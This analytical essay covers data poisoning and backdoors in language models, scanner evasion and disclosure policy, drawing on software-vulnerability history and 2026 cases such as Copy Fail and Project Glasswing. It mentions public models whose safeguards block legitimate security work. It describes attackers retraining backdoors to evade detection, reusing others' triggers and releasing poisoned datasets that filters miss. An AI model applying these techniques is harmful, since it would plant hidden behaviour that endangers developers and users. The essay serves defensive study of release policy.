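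Trying to evade this method made the attacker's backdoor less reliable. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for differing from a clean model. Even the weakest penalty they tried cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to less than half, and the Harry Potter group still ranked ninth or 31st of 518, depending on which prompts the penalty covered. They tested only this backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tried a similar disguise in *ToxScreen*. Backdoors that disabled refusals mostly failed to take hold, but many of those that made a model write negatively still worked.

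### What a stranger can do with someone else's trigger

Haselhorst and colleagues considered whether attackers could use their method to find and exploit hidden behaviour. They concluded that it favours auditors, because it requires a clean model and access to the suspect model's internal activity, and because it reveals the general area of a trigger instead of its exact wording.

The argument about access is strong for models kept on a company's own servers, but anyone can examine an open-weight model. The argument about exact words is weaker, because a broad trigger doesn't depend on exact words. Someone who learned that a model reacts strangely to Harry Potter and obsessive fans of fictional series could probably activate the backdoor within a few attempts.

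A better reason to expect attackers to gain little is that a stranger, who didn't plant the backdoor, often has no use for it. If the backdoor disables refusals, a jailbreak has the same effect, and GCG can find jailbreaks without knowing the trigger. If it makes an agent run a program from the original attacker's server, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments, a stranger who activates it only helps the original attacker. The stranger gains most when the model resists jailbreaks and the backdoor does something useful to any attacker, such as writing code with security flaws that the stranger can later exploit.

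The attackers who gain most from published scanners are the ones who plant backdoors, because they can test their work before they release it. They can run Microsoft's scanner on their own model and retrain the model if the scanner finds the trigger. An auditor can make this harder by using several methods that rely on different evidence, such as memorised text, changes to the weights and differences from a clean model. Nobody has yet shown how difficult it would be for an attacker to evade all of them at once.

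## Does publishing a flaw help if it cannot be fixed quickly?

An auditor who finds a backdoor, or a new way of planting one, has to decide whom to tell and when. Security researchers who work on ordinary software have argued about this for decades. They also have data on how often two people find the same flaw and how quickly attacks and repairs follow once a flaw is public.

### From full disclosure to deadlines

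A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker can use, for example to take over a computer. An exploit is a program that takes advantage of a vulnerability. Developers fix the vulnerability with a patch, a change to the code that each user has to install.

The simplest policy is to report a flaw privately to the developers and wait, but some developers took a very long time to respond. According to Ozment (2005), frustration with these delays led in the 1990s to public mailing lists such as Bugtraq, where people posted flaws. Supporters of this practice, called full disclosure, wanted to warn users and pressure developers. Opponents pointed out that attackers could read the lists too.

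Coordinated disclosure is a compromise. The finder tells the developers privately but sets a deadline, often 90 days, after which the details become public whether or not there is a patch. Until then, everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret under an embargo.

Whether any of these policies reduces harm depends mainly on how soon attackers would have found the flaw anyway and whether publication speeds up repair more than it speeds up attacks. Publication does little harm if attackers would soon have found the flaw themselves.

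### The case for keeping quiet

Rescorla (2005), in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, considered a researcher who is the first person to find a flaw. Let C_pub be the cost of attacks after the flaw becomes public, and C_priv the cost of attacks by a small group who learn of it earlier. The expected harm depends on whether an attacker finds the flaw independently:

| Choice | Nobody else finds it | An attacker finds it |
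|---|---|---|
| Disclose | C_pub | C_pub |
| Keep quiet | 0 | C_priv + C_pub |

If p is the chance that an attacker finds it, disclosure reduces the expected cost only when

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

or, rearranged, when p is greater than C_pub / (C_priv + C_pub).

Rescorla assumed that the patch comes out at the same time as the announcement. The harm from attacks after the announcement (C_pub) is still large because many users take months to install patches. The harm from attacks while the flaw is secret (C_priv) is probably smaller because fewer attackers know about it. If C_priv is a quarter of C_pub, disclosure reduces expected harm only when p, the probability that attackers would find the flaw on their own, is above 80%. Even if C_priv equals C_pub, p has to be above 50%.

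Rescorla thought that the chance of someone rediscovering a flaw was usually low, as it would be if a program had a great many flaws and people found them in random order. Finding and fixing flaws could still be worthwhile if it depleted the supply, but then people should find fewer flaws as a program ages. Rescorla's data could not rule out a constant rate of discovery.

When the paper was circulating in 2004, a critic on one mailing list disputed the assumption that bugs are found in random order. The critic said that long experience suggested the opposite, because people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) replied that this was "an open question which hasn't received enough study".

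In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) tested whether software improves with age, using 7.5 years of flaws in 15 versions of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its focus on security. They traced each flaw back to the version where it first appeared, and 62% were already in the oldest version they studied. People reported flaws in this old code less and less often, so the supply seemed to be running down, but slowly. The median lifetime of those flaws was at least 2.6 years. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later studied 22 years of OpenBSD and nine years of the Firefox browser and found that both became more secure.

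At least for well-maintained programs, these results weaken Rescorla's argument that fixing flaws achieves little. They don't establish p, the chance that two people find the same flaw, because the supply of flaws can shrink even if that chance is low.

### How often others find the same flaw

Two studies from 2017 measured the chance that someone else finds the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the policy research organisation RAND, examined more than 200 zero-day flaws, which are flaws unknown to the software's developers. The data came from a private group that had built exploits for them between 2002 and 2016. The flaws stayed out of public view for 6.9 years on average. In a given year, someone else found and disclosed about 5.7% of them.

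*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap. It estimated that 12.7% of flaws overall had been reported by more than one person, with rates ranging from 10.8% for the Chrome browser to 21.9% for the Android operating system.

The studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart could count a rediscovery only if the flaw became public, so they missed flaws that another group had found and kept secret. Ablon (2017) acknowledged in a talk that comparing several private collections would have been better. Herr and colleagues counted duplicate reports of flaws in popular products, for which companies pay rewards and many people search the same code. Their figure is the share of flaws that someone rediscovered during the study, which is not strictly a yearly rate.

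If the yearly chance of rediscovery is always r, the chance that nobody finds the flaw in t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. The chance that someone does is therefore

1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

With r at 5.7% and t at five years, this is 1 − 0.943⁵, or about 25%. The table treats the figures from Herr and colleagues as yearly rates and adds an invented rate of 50%:

| Yearly rate | Within 90 days | Within 5 years | Within 10 years |
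|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's private collection) | 1.4% | 25% | 44% |
| 12.7% (Herr and colleagues, overall) | 3.3% | 49% | 74% |
| 21.9% (Android) | 5.9% | 71% | 92% |
| 50% (invented) | 16% | 97% | 99.9% |

If disclosure helps only when p is above 80%, as in the earlier example, p would take 27 years to reach that level at RAND's rate, 6.5 years at the rate for Android and just over two years at a rate of 50%. Rescorla's conclusion therefore depends heavily on r.

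The formula probably understates the risk of short embargoes. Herr and colleagues found that over 60% of rediscoveries in Chrome and Android happened within a month of the first disclosure. For Chrome, that is about 6.5% of all flaws, whereas the formula predicts less than 1%. One likely reason is that a new tool or idea leads several people to search the same part of a program at once.

### How publication affects patches and attacks

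There is good evidence that publishing a flaw makes developers release patches faster. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that developers who had not yet released a patch were about two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment once the flaw was public. This supports setting deadlines for publication, since a developer who expects publication has a similar reason to hurry.

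Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, used data from honeypots, computers set up to attract attacks, to study how attacks change when a patch appears. Attacks jumped and then gradually declined when the patch was for a previously unpublished flaw, but fell when the flaw was already public. A patch can reveal a flaw because attackers can compare the old code with the new.

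In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitraş (2012) searched records from 11 million computers for attacks on flaws that were not yet public. They found 18 such flaws, which attackers had been using for an average of 312 days before disclosure. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000.

This fits Rescorla's view that most attacks come after publication, but the number of attacks is a poor measure of damage because people with a secret exploit often save it for valuable targets. Since attackers were already using all 18 flaws before publication, the study can't show how often publication leads to attacks on a flaw that nobody would otherwise have used.

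Recent figures suggest that attackers are much faster than those installing patches. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on data from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026. High-severity flaws were exploited within three days on average, according to *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026). Yet organisations took a median of 87 days to patch flaws that attackers were known to be exploiting, according to *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026). *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) adds that repair times have been rising.

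These figures cover only flaws that somebody exploited, so they overstate the danger of publishing a typical flaw. Townsend reports that AI appeared in only 8% of the incidents Rapid7 tracked, so AI is not the main reason for the attackers' speed so far.

### Copy Fail and Dirty Frag

Two cases from spring 2026 show how the old arrangements can fail. Copy Fail was a flaw in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system that let anyone with an ordinary account on an affected machine take full control of it. Taeyang Lee of the security company Theori found the flaw, partly with the company's AI scanner, according to Tenable's *Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026).

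UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)* (2026) reports that the kernel's security team was told of the flaw on 23 March and that the patch was in the kernel's main code by 1 April. The flaw became public on 29 April, and a reliable exploit was available within 24 hours.

Coordinated disclosure worked here in that the patch was ready four weeks before the announcement. But most people get the kernel through a distribution, a packaged version of Linux. When Tenable published its advice, it noted that some major distributions had not yet shipped the fix, so their users did not yet benefit from the early patch.

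Copy Fail also prompted others to look for similar mistakes. One of them, the independent researcher Hyunwoo Kim, found the pair of flaws known as Dirty Frag in late April (Infosecurity Magazine, *Rushed Patches Follow Broken Embargo on New Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Another researcher, Kuan-Ting Chen, independently reported the second flaw nine hours after Kim did, according to a timeline by the security company Reconix (2026) based on Kim's account and public archives.

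At Android's yearly rediscovery rate, spread evenly over the year, the chance of rediscovery within nine hours would be about 1 in 4,000. One case can't establish a new rate, but it shows what can happen when many people learn from a published flaw where to look.

Dirty Frag was meant to stay secret until 12 May. However, Linux developers work in public, and a fix for one of the flaws entered a public code archive on 7 May. In *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag*, SiCk (2026) describes reading the fix, recognising the flaw and publishing a working exploit that day, without knowing about the embargo. The Record reports that Kim also released the full details on 7 May, saying that an unrelated third party had published the exploit. According to Reconix's timeline, the distributions learned of the problem only that day, so their part of the embargo lasted only hours.

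SiCk's account does not mention AI, and a skilled person could have done the same ten years ago, but AI makes this kind of work easier. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, a test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. An attacker with such a model could check every public change to a program for signs that it repairs a security flaw. For software developed in the open, an embargo may then give very little protection once the fix is visible.

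Fixing a flaw quickly also carries risks. In a message Schaumann (2026) quoted on a security mailing list, Kim wrote that the Dirty Frag patch had accidentally made another flaw exploitable for about nine days. Others on the list disputed which versions were affected.

### A backlog of reported flaws

The largest test of AI-assisted disclosure so far is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started in April 2026 to find flaws in important software. The company keeps a public ledger of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. Each entry begins as a hash, which Anthropic can later use to prove what it had found.

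In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed in the ledger. Another 4,866 had been sent to the projects' maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). By these counts, only about 4% of reported flaws were marked as fixed.

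Anthropic (2026) gives a better figure on its dashboard, where 629 of 5,087 reported flaws, or 12%, have patches. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, while the 217 are only those marked "fixed" in the ledger.

The trend also depends on which count is used. VulnCheck found only 15 new fixes in the ledger between September and November. The dashboard's count of patched flaws rose by 208 over the same period, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) recorded in September in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. Maintainers received reports of about 2,800 more flaws in that time, so repair is falling behind on either measure.

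Before anyone can fix a flaw, someone has to check that it is real. Anthropic had 37,966 candidate flaws by November, and outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them. The firms confirmed 94% of those they reviewed, but maintainers can be harder to convince. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had published 34 reports. They rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, rated six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine.

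Cornelißen reports that since 26 October curl has accepted reports of low- and medium-severity flaws only in public, because so many were arriving. This is a return to full disclosure for minor flaws. In the 1990s people published flaws because developers were ignoring private reports, whereas curl made the change because its developers could no longer handle every report in private.

AI has not yet sped up repair to the same extent. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked two leading models to patch six serious flaws, including Copy Fail. The models rarely fixed a flaw completely without changing how the program worked. They often blocked one route to the flaw and left others open. These were hard cases, and newer models may do better. Large companies with their own security staff already seem to cope better than volunteers.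 In an early report on Glasswing, Anthropic said Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

The ledger is also relevant to rediscovery, but VulnCheck misread its 1,654 entries marked as duplicates as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own. Better evidence is Garrity's finding in September that maintainers had patched 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. In June, VulnCheck (2026) had also described an OpenSSL flaw that the company AISLE found and fixed well before Anthropic's report.

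The 2017 rediscovery rates are therefore probably too low for software that many people now scan with similar models. If AI pushed the yearly rate to 50%, there would be a 16% chance that someone else would find a flaw during a 90-day embargo, and withholding it would rarely keep it secret for long. But finding a flaw is very different from using it in an attack. VulnCheck found evidence of real attacks on only two of 442 publicly catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic.

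### What it takes to repair a model

Shevlane and Dafoe's case for publishing software flaws rested on the ease of patching them. The Linux cases show that even a software patch can be late or incomplete, but the usual ways of repairing a model are worse in at least one respect:

| Repair | Cost | Completeness | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software patch | Usually modest | Often complete, sometimes faulty | Everyone who installs it |
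| Filtering training data | Moderate, with some loss of good data | Partial | Users of future models |
| Retraining from scratch | The cost of a new model | Complete only if the new data is clean | Users who switch to the new model |
| Removing a backdoor from a finished model | Far less than retraining | Uncertain and hard to check | Users of the repaired version |
| Recalling released weights | Low | Leaves the flaw in every copy | People who hear the warning and stop using the model |

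Filtering training data makes a poisoning attack more work but may not stop it. If a backdoor needs 250 poisoned documents, a filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents forces the attacker to plant 2,500. Filtering also comes too late for models already trained.

The cost of retraining varies enormously with the size of the model and the amount of training text. By a common estimate, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. The largest model in Souly and colleagues' study, with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion tokens, would therefore take about 2 × 10²² operations. Assuming a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2.50 an hour, this would take about 14,000 hours and cost $35,000. A model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on 100 times as much text, would cost 10,000 times as much, or $350 million. A university could retrain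 the 13-billion-parameter model because of a single bad dataset, but hardly anyone would spend $350 million for that reason.

Developers therefore have a strong incentive to repair the finished model instead. A programmer can check a software patch by rerunning the exploit and reading the changed code. A model's developer can check that the old trigger no longer works, but others may still work, as Abad and colleagues found with image classifiers.

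A developer recalling a model's weights can only delete the files it hosts and warn people who already have copies. Users who want a safe model will heed the warning. But if the flaw makes the model comply with harmful requests, the person holding the old copy may be an attacker, who has no reason to replace it. Most software patches don't have this problem, because they protect the people who install them.

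### Where the comparison with software holds

Open-weight models have a supply chain much like that of Linux. People fine-tune a base model and share their versions, much as distributions package the kernel. A fix to the base model doesn't reach these versions until someone rebuilds them. An embargo that covers only the original developer would leave users of the fine-tuned versions exposed, as happened with Copy Fail.

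Releasing a repair could also reveal a flaw in an open-weight model. Khilar found triggers by comparing a backdoored model's weights with those of a clean original. If a developer released a repaired version alongside the backdoored one, an attacker might find the triggers by comparing the two, much as SiCk worked back from the Linux fix. Khilar did not test repaired models.

A company that runs a model on its own servers is in a better position than the Linux developers were, because it can replace the model before announcing anything, and outsiders never see what changed. Until it has a proper repair, it can return to an earlier version or block inputs that contain a known trigger. For such models, a private report with a deadline could work at least as well as it does for software. But if a full repair requires retraining, 90 days may be enough only for a temporary measure.

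### Where it fails

Rescorla argues for silence on the assumption that a flaw does no harm until an attacker discovers it. That is reasonable for a programmer's mistake, but an attacker who planted a backdoor already knows about it. In Rescorla's table, keeping quiet about a backdoor can lead to the harmless outcome only if the attacker never uses it.

If the backdoor will eventually become public, p is effectively 1 and the condition for disclosure becomes C_priv + C_pub > C_pub, which is true whenever the attacker's secret use does any damage. If the backdoor would otherwise stay secret forever, disclosure still reduces total damage when the attacker's secret use would do more damage than others would do after learning of the backdoor. The damage others would do will often be small, since strangers usually have little use for someone else's backdoor. Users can also stop using the model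 as soon as they hear about the backdoor, without waiting for a repair.

Accidental weaknesses are harder to judge. Researchers have been publishing adversarial examples for over a decade without anyone finding a complete fix. If someone publishes a general way to jailbreak a popular open-weight model, attackers can use it immediately and may be able to use it for as long as copies of the model exist. The main argument for publishing it is that others would soon have found it anyway. That is plausible when anyone can download the model and run a published search method on it, but nobody has measured how often flaws in models are rediscovered, as Herr and colleagues did for software.

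A new poisoning method may affect every developer that collects text from the web. A private report would have to reach all of them, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. A developer warned before its next training run can still change which pages it collects and how it filters them, but once training has finished, only the expensive or uncertain repairs remain. A publication deadline tied to developers' training schedules would make more sense here than a fixed 90 days, but companies usually keep those schedules secret.

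## Can the form of release favour auditors?

A method for poisoning data or finding triggers can work on one model after another, so it is more like a security tool than a software flaw, which a patch eventually makes useless. Security researchers have argued for thirty years about whether to release their tools publicly, and have tried several ways of letting defenders benefit first.

### SATAN's six-week head start

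In 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned computer networks for known weaknesses and explained how to fix them. In *What SATAN Is* (1995), they called it a "two-edged sword". They said they also had more intrusive tools, like those intruders used, but did not intend to give them away.

SATAN's developers released it in stages. Under their schedule, reposted on a mailing list as *Summary*, selected expert sites received it on 24 February, selected major sites on 15 March, and everyone else on 5 April. The CERT Coordination Center (1995), which advised organisations on computer security, used an early copy to list the weaknesses SATAN scanned for, and to explain how to fix them and how to recognise a scan. It said the weaknesses were not new, but warned that an easy way to find them increased the threat to sites that had not fixed them.

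The Independent reported that an industry newspaper had compared the release to "mailing assault rifles to 5,000 random homes". People downloaded tens of thousands of copies in two days. At the end of that week, Time's *The Devil in the Network* reported that the feared wave of attacks had not appeared. That was too soon to judge, but Bill Cheswick of Bell Laboratories gave Time a better reason for optimism when he said that attackers already had such tools and defenders found them much harder to get. If he was right, most of the gain from the release went to inexperienced administrators.

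### Tools that break in

SATAN reported weaknesses without exploiting them, but many later tools can carry out attacks. Metasploit is a free collection of exploits with software for running them. Cobalt Strike is a commercial program for controlling computers after a break-in. Penetration testers, whom organisations hire to attack their own systems, use both to imitate real intruders.

Real intruders also use security tools such as Cobalt Strike and Metasploit. In 2020 the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers that attackers used to control infected computers. About a quarter of them ran one of these two tools, according to Sharma's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*.

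Supporters of open release say that testers need realistic tools and that defenders learn to detect whatever the testers use. The security blogger scriptjunkie cites Mimikatz, a Windows password-stealing tool that led Microsoft to strengthen Windows' protections. In IBM's *When offensive security knowledge becomes AI training data*, Patrick Fussell says that government hackers adopted Mimikatz almost immediately. Attackers therefore gained first, while defenders had to wait for Microsoft's new protections.

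In *Security community tools help intruders*, Bejtlich accepts much of the case for publishing tools but thinks its supporters ignore the harms. Free tools save attackers the expense of developing their own. They also make intruders harder to identify, because anyone could have used the same tool. Researchers often reply that they only recreate what the best attackers already have, but Bejtlich doubts this, since many of those attackers now use the public tools. Bejtlich does not expect researchers to stop publishing, and asks them to release each tool with advice on detection and protection.

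### What Intezer's study could show

In *VB2020*, a summary of research at the security company Intezer, Litvak (2020) wrote that very little evidence supported either side. Litvak searched malware for code from public attack tools and added cases from other companies' reports. ZDNet's *Malware gangs love open source offensive hacking tools* (2020) says the study covered 129 tools, but The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* (2020) describes only 109 projects, 80 checked for reused code and 29 taken from reports.

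Attackers at every level used public tools, from careless criminals who pasted in code they barely understood to groups working for governments. Turla, one of the more sophisticated groups, began its attacks with Metasploit so that a failed attempt would not reveal who was responsible, which supports Bejtlich's point about identification.

Attackers rarely used tools that took real understanding to operate. They also mostly ignored public tools for stealing passwords, except Mimikatz. Litvak thought this was because criminal forums offered better ones. Publishing a tool gives attackers little if they already have better ones.

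Intezer's *Turning Open Source Against Malware* (2020) could not show what attackers would have done without the popular tools. Someone who downloads a free tool might otherwise have written one, bought one or given up. The study found that security companies' reports had mentioned such tools increasingly often since 2015, but the companies may also have become better at recognising them. The study did not measure the benefit to defenders either, and Litvak told The Daily Swig that hard data on it was missing.

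Litvak suggested that researchers either make their tools harder to use or build in odd values that make them easier to detect. Mimikatz, for example, can forge a Windows login pass that lasts ten years by default, which is highly unusual. Intezer also found almost undetected malware from the Lazarus group by searching for code from a public library. A shared tool can therefore make an attack both more likely to work and more likely to be caught.

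The odd values seem better for auditors than complexity, which also shuts out auditors with little time or training. A distinctive value does not hinder honest users. Skilled attackers will remove it, but Litvak found that careless ones often leave such traces behind.

### The campaign against cracked copies

Cobalt Strike was never free, but criminals bought cracked copies on illegal marketplaces. According to The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says*, a US court in March 2023 allowed Microsoft, a health-industry security group and Fortra, the program's owner, to act against the criminals' servers.

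Two years later, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* (2025) reported that the number of unauthorised copies in use had fallen by 80%. In one police operation, internet companies took down 593 of the 690 addresses investigators reported to them.

Outside counts suggest a slower decline. Recorded Future found Cobalt Strike on two thirds of the servers running such tools in 2024. Its *2025 Year in Review* put the share at about half, but notes that comparisons between years are imperfect because the company keeps adding programs to its searches. The share can also fall because use of other tools has grown.

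The steepest fall came later. Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update Jan* (2026) counts the servers that control infected computers:

| Program | July to December 2025 | January to June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobalt Strike | 3,451 | 1,110 | −68% |
| Sliver | 1,904 | 3,008 | +58% |
| All control servers | 21,425 | 14,952 | −30% |

Sliver is a free, open-source alternative to Cobalt Strike, and Sharma reports that after its 2020 count, Recorded Future already expected attackers to use Sliver more. Sliver's gain equals a little under half of Cobalt Strike's loss, so some attackers may have switched tools. Spamhaus leaves open whether the crackdown or attackers' preferences caused the shift.

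Cobalt Strike's licence helped, because it gave Fortra legal grounds to act against cracked copies. Nobody can bring the same case against Sliver's users, because anyone may copy Sliver. But restricting Cobalt Strike achieves less when attackers can use Sliver for free instead.

### GPT-2 and Grover

OpenAI described the staged release of GPT-2, which began in February 2019, as "an experiment in responsible disclosure". By October, two master's students at Brown University had built and published their own version. Shevlane and Dafoe report that the students wanted to show that an attacker could easily do the same and that holding back the weights was pointless.

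OpenAI's lead over outsiders lasted eight months at most. It gave people time to discuss the risks, but a head start is most useful when defenders have specific work to do. SATAN's early users had a list of weaknesses to fix, while people worried about fake news had nothing comparable.

The University of Washington team behind Grover, a model built to write fake news, argued for openness. It immediately published the code for building the model and its dataset, but at first it gave the larger weights only to researchers who asked by email, and released them to everyone several months later. Both teams held back their largest models for a time, although they defended opposite principles. Grover's arrangement at least let outside researchers work on detection before the full release.

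### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used a restricted release on a larger scale in 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026), the company feared that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could enable cyberattacks unless software makers first tested it against their own products. On 7 April it gave them access through Project Glasswing. Willison, an independent developer, supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026).

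Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. In June the company invited about 150 more organisations to join. The head start has helped much less with fixing flaws than with finding them, as the backlog of unpatched flaws shows.

The length of the lead depends on what counts as its end. According to an unofficial website, mythos.one, Anthropic released a related model, Fable 5, to the public on 9 June, nine weeks after Glasswing began. Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to a different model, and only trusted partners could use Mythos 5, a version without some of these safeguards. Restrictions on hacking therefore remained after the public release. In October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said the company's public models still blocked most security work, but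 vetted professionals could apply for one of three levels of access.

Attackers might also get an equally capable model from someone else. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), Anthropic said it expected many other companies to have one within six to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027, and warned that they might release theirs without safeguards.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier, a security expert, disputes that there was much of a lead. He denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and objects that Anthropic expects people to trust its results without seeing the details. If Schneier is right, the restriction kept little from attackers, because they could use another model, much as they could use Sliver. Finding ten thousand flaws is a lot of useful work either way, but it does not show whether Mythos is better, since nobody has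 published what another model would have found with the same money and staff.

### The cost of choosing partners

That dispute is hard to resolve because independent researchers could not freely test the model. Anthropic mostly chose partners whose software many others rely on. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This choice is a sensible way to protect the public quickly, but it favours organisations that fix software over those that might check the developer's claims. Anthropic said it would prioritise safety testers in a later expansion.

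Two hundred partners are also very few, since Anthropic estimates that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need the most advanced tools. Those left out have to rely on public models, whose safeguards sometimes block legitimate work. Approved users can also lose access because of decisions made by others. According to a notice on Anthropic's website, the US government ordered the suspension of all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under its export rules.

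Letting in more partners makes leaks more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each partner independently has a 0.5% chance of leaking access during the restricted period. The chance of at least one leak is then 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. The damage depends on what leaks. A company can close a stolen account, but it cannot recall stolen copies, as Fortra found with older versions of Cobalt Strike.

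Fussell expects more security researchers to share their best work only in private groups, because AI companies train models on public material and those models then help beginners carry out attacks. In Fussell's view, this would keep advanced techniques effective longer and let trusted defenders hear about them earlier. But newcomers would find it harder to learn, and companies that build detectors from public research would have to pay for private partnerships. For model security, this would probably widen the gap between auditors inside large developers and everyone else.

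### Dividing up a model-security paper

Researchers who study poisoning or backdoors can also restrict part of their work instead of all of it. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest comparing the possible forms of release, from the basic insight to ready-made tools, and putting extra effort into the parts that help defenders. The parts of a typical paper differ a good deal:

| Part | Attackers who gain most | Auditors who gain most | Cost to replication if withheld |
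|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Those who thought the attack was impractical | Developers who thought the same | Nobody knows there is a result to check |
| Method | Skilled people who lacked the idea | Teams designing detectors | A failed replication proves little |
| Code | People who could not write it | Small teams | Extra work and accidental differences |
| Poisoned data | Anyone who can supply a whole training set | Teams testing data filters | Filters cannot be compared on the same examples |
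| Backdoored models | People who pass them off as clean | Teams that cannot afford the training | The full cost of training them again |
| Triggers | Users of a model already in circulation | Teams checking a scanner's answers | Nobody can confirm that the backdoor works |

Souly and colleagues published the finding and method of their 250-document study, but not the code or data. This kept a ready-made kit from unskilled attackers but did not limit the spread of the finding, which inspired the Poison Fountain campaign. It is hard to release only part of a finding, because a single sentence conveys most of it.

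Other researchers faced higher costs. Repeating all 72 training runs would cost roughly $440,000, on the assumptions used earlier for the cost of retraining. Outsiders could check that the backdoor works with a single run of the smallest model, for about $75, but they would need the expensive runs to check the claim about model size. An attacker has no reason to repeat the experiment.

That makes trained models the best candidates for release. A laboratory model with a known backdoor gives attackers little, since anyone who wants to pass off a tampered model as clean can cheaply make one by altering an open-weight model. But for an auditor with a small budget, such a model may be the only way to test a scanner on a backdoor planted in pretraining. A clear label and a trigger with a harmless effect would reduce the remaining risk.

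Hu and colleagues, who planted a backdoor in models that operate a computer, released their code. This was riskier than publishing matching clean and poisoned models and giving the code only to researchers who asked, because the attack's success depended so much on the wording of the poisoned documents. People building detectors would have lost little under the more restricted release, but others could not easily have tested how few documents the more effective trigger needs. The paper left that question open, and developers need the answer. With the code, a group could test this for about $4,200 per run of the largest model, not counting the later training that turns it into an agent.

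When a company keeps a flawed model private, researchers can recreate similar flaws in open models, as they did for Gemini 3 Flash, but outsiders still can't check the original result.

Poisoned data carries a risk that the other parts of a release do not. Documents posted on a public web page may end up in someone's training data by accident, and a few hundred might be enough to plant a simple backdoor. Researchers can put the documents in an encrypted archive and publish the password alongside it. A person can then open the archive, but a program that collects web text will probably skip it. Researchers can also add an unusual string to every document, as Litvak advises, so that developers can find and remove copies. An attacker can delete the string, so it protects mainly against accidents and careless copying.

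The case for withholding data is strongest when a dataset can be used in an attack without further work. Someone could rename Draganov and colleagues' poisoned examples and offer them to developers for fine-tuning, and most filters would miss them. Researchers could share such a dataset with people who build filters and publish only a harmless version, such as one that transfers a preference for a country.

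Triggers are worth hiding for a different reason. If everyone knows the triggers in a set of test models, designers can tune a scanner to find those triggers, and they will learn little about how well it finds others. The organisers of a test could publish some models with their triggers for practice and keep the rest secret for scoring. They could publish a hash of each secret trigger in advance, to prove later that they had not changed it. They would need to add a long random string to a short trigger such as "pls" before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could hash likely triggers until one matched.

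The organisers could also keep the test models on their own servers and run any scanner that outsiders submit. Independent auditors could then compete on equal terms without anyone choosing partners or handing out weights. The organisers would have to pay for the computing and limit the number of attempts, because designers who see a score after every change can gradually fit their scanner to the secret models.

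Withholding code probably protects less than it did in 2019. Fussell argues that AI has narrowed the gap between knowing that a technique exists and being able to carry it out. A model that can write working code from a paper's description removes much of the delay that withholding code causes. It does not remove the cost of training dozens of large models, which falls mainly on the people trying to check the result.
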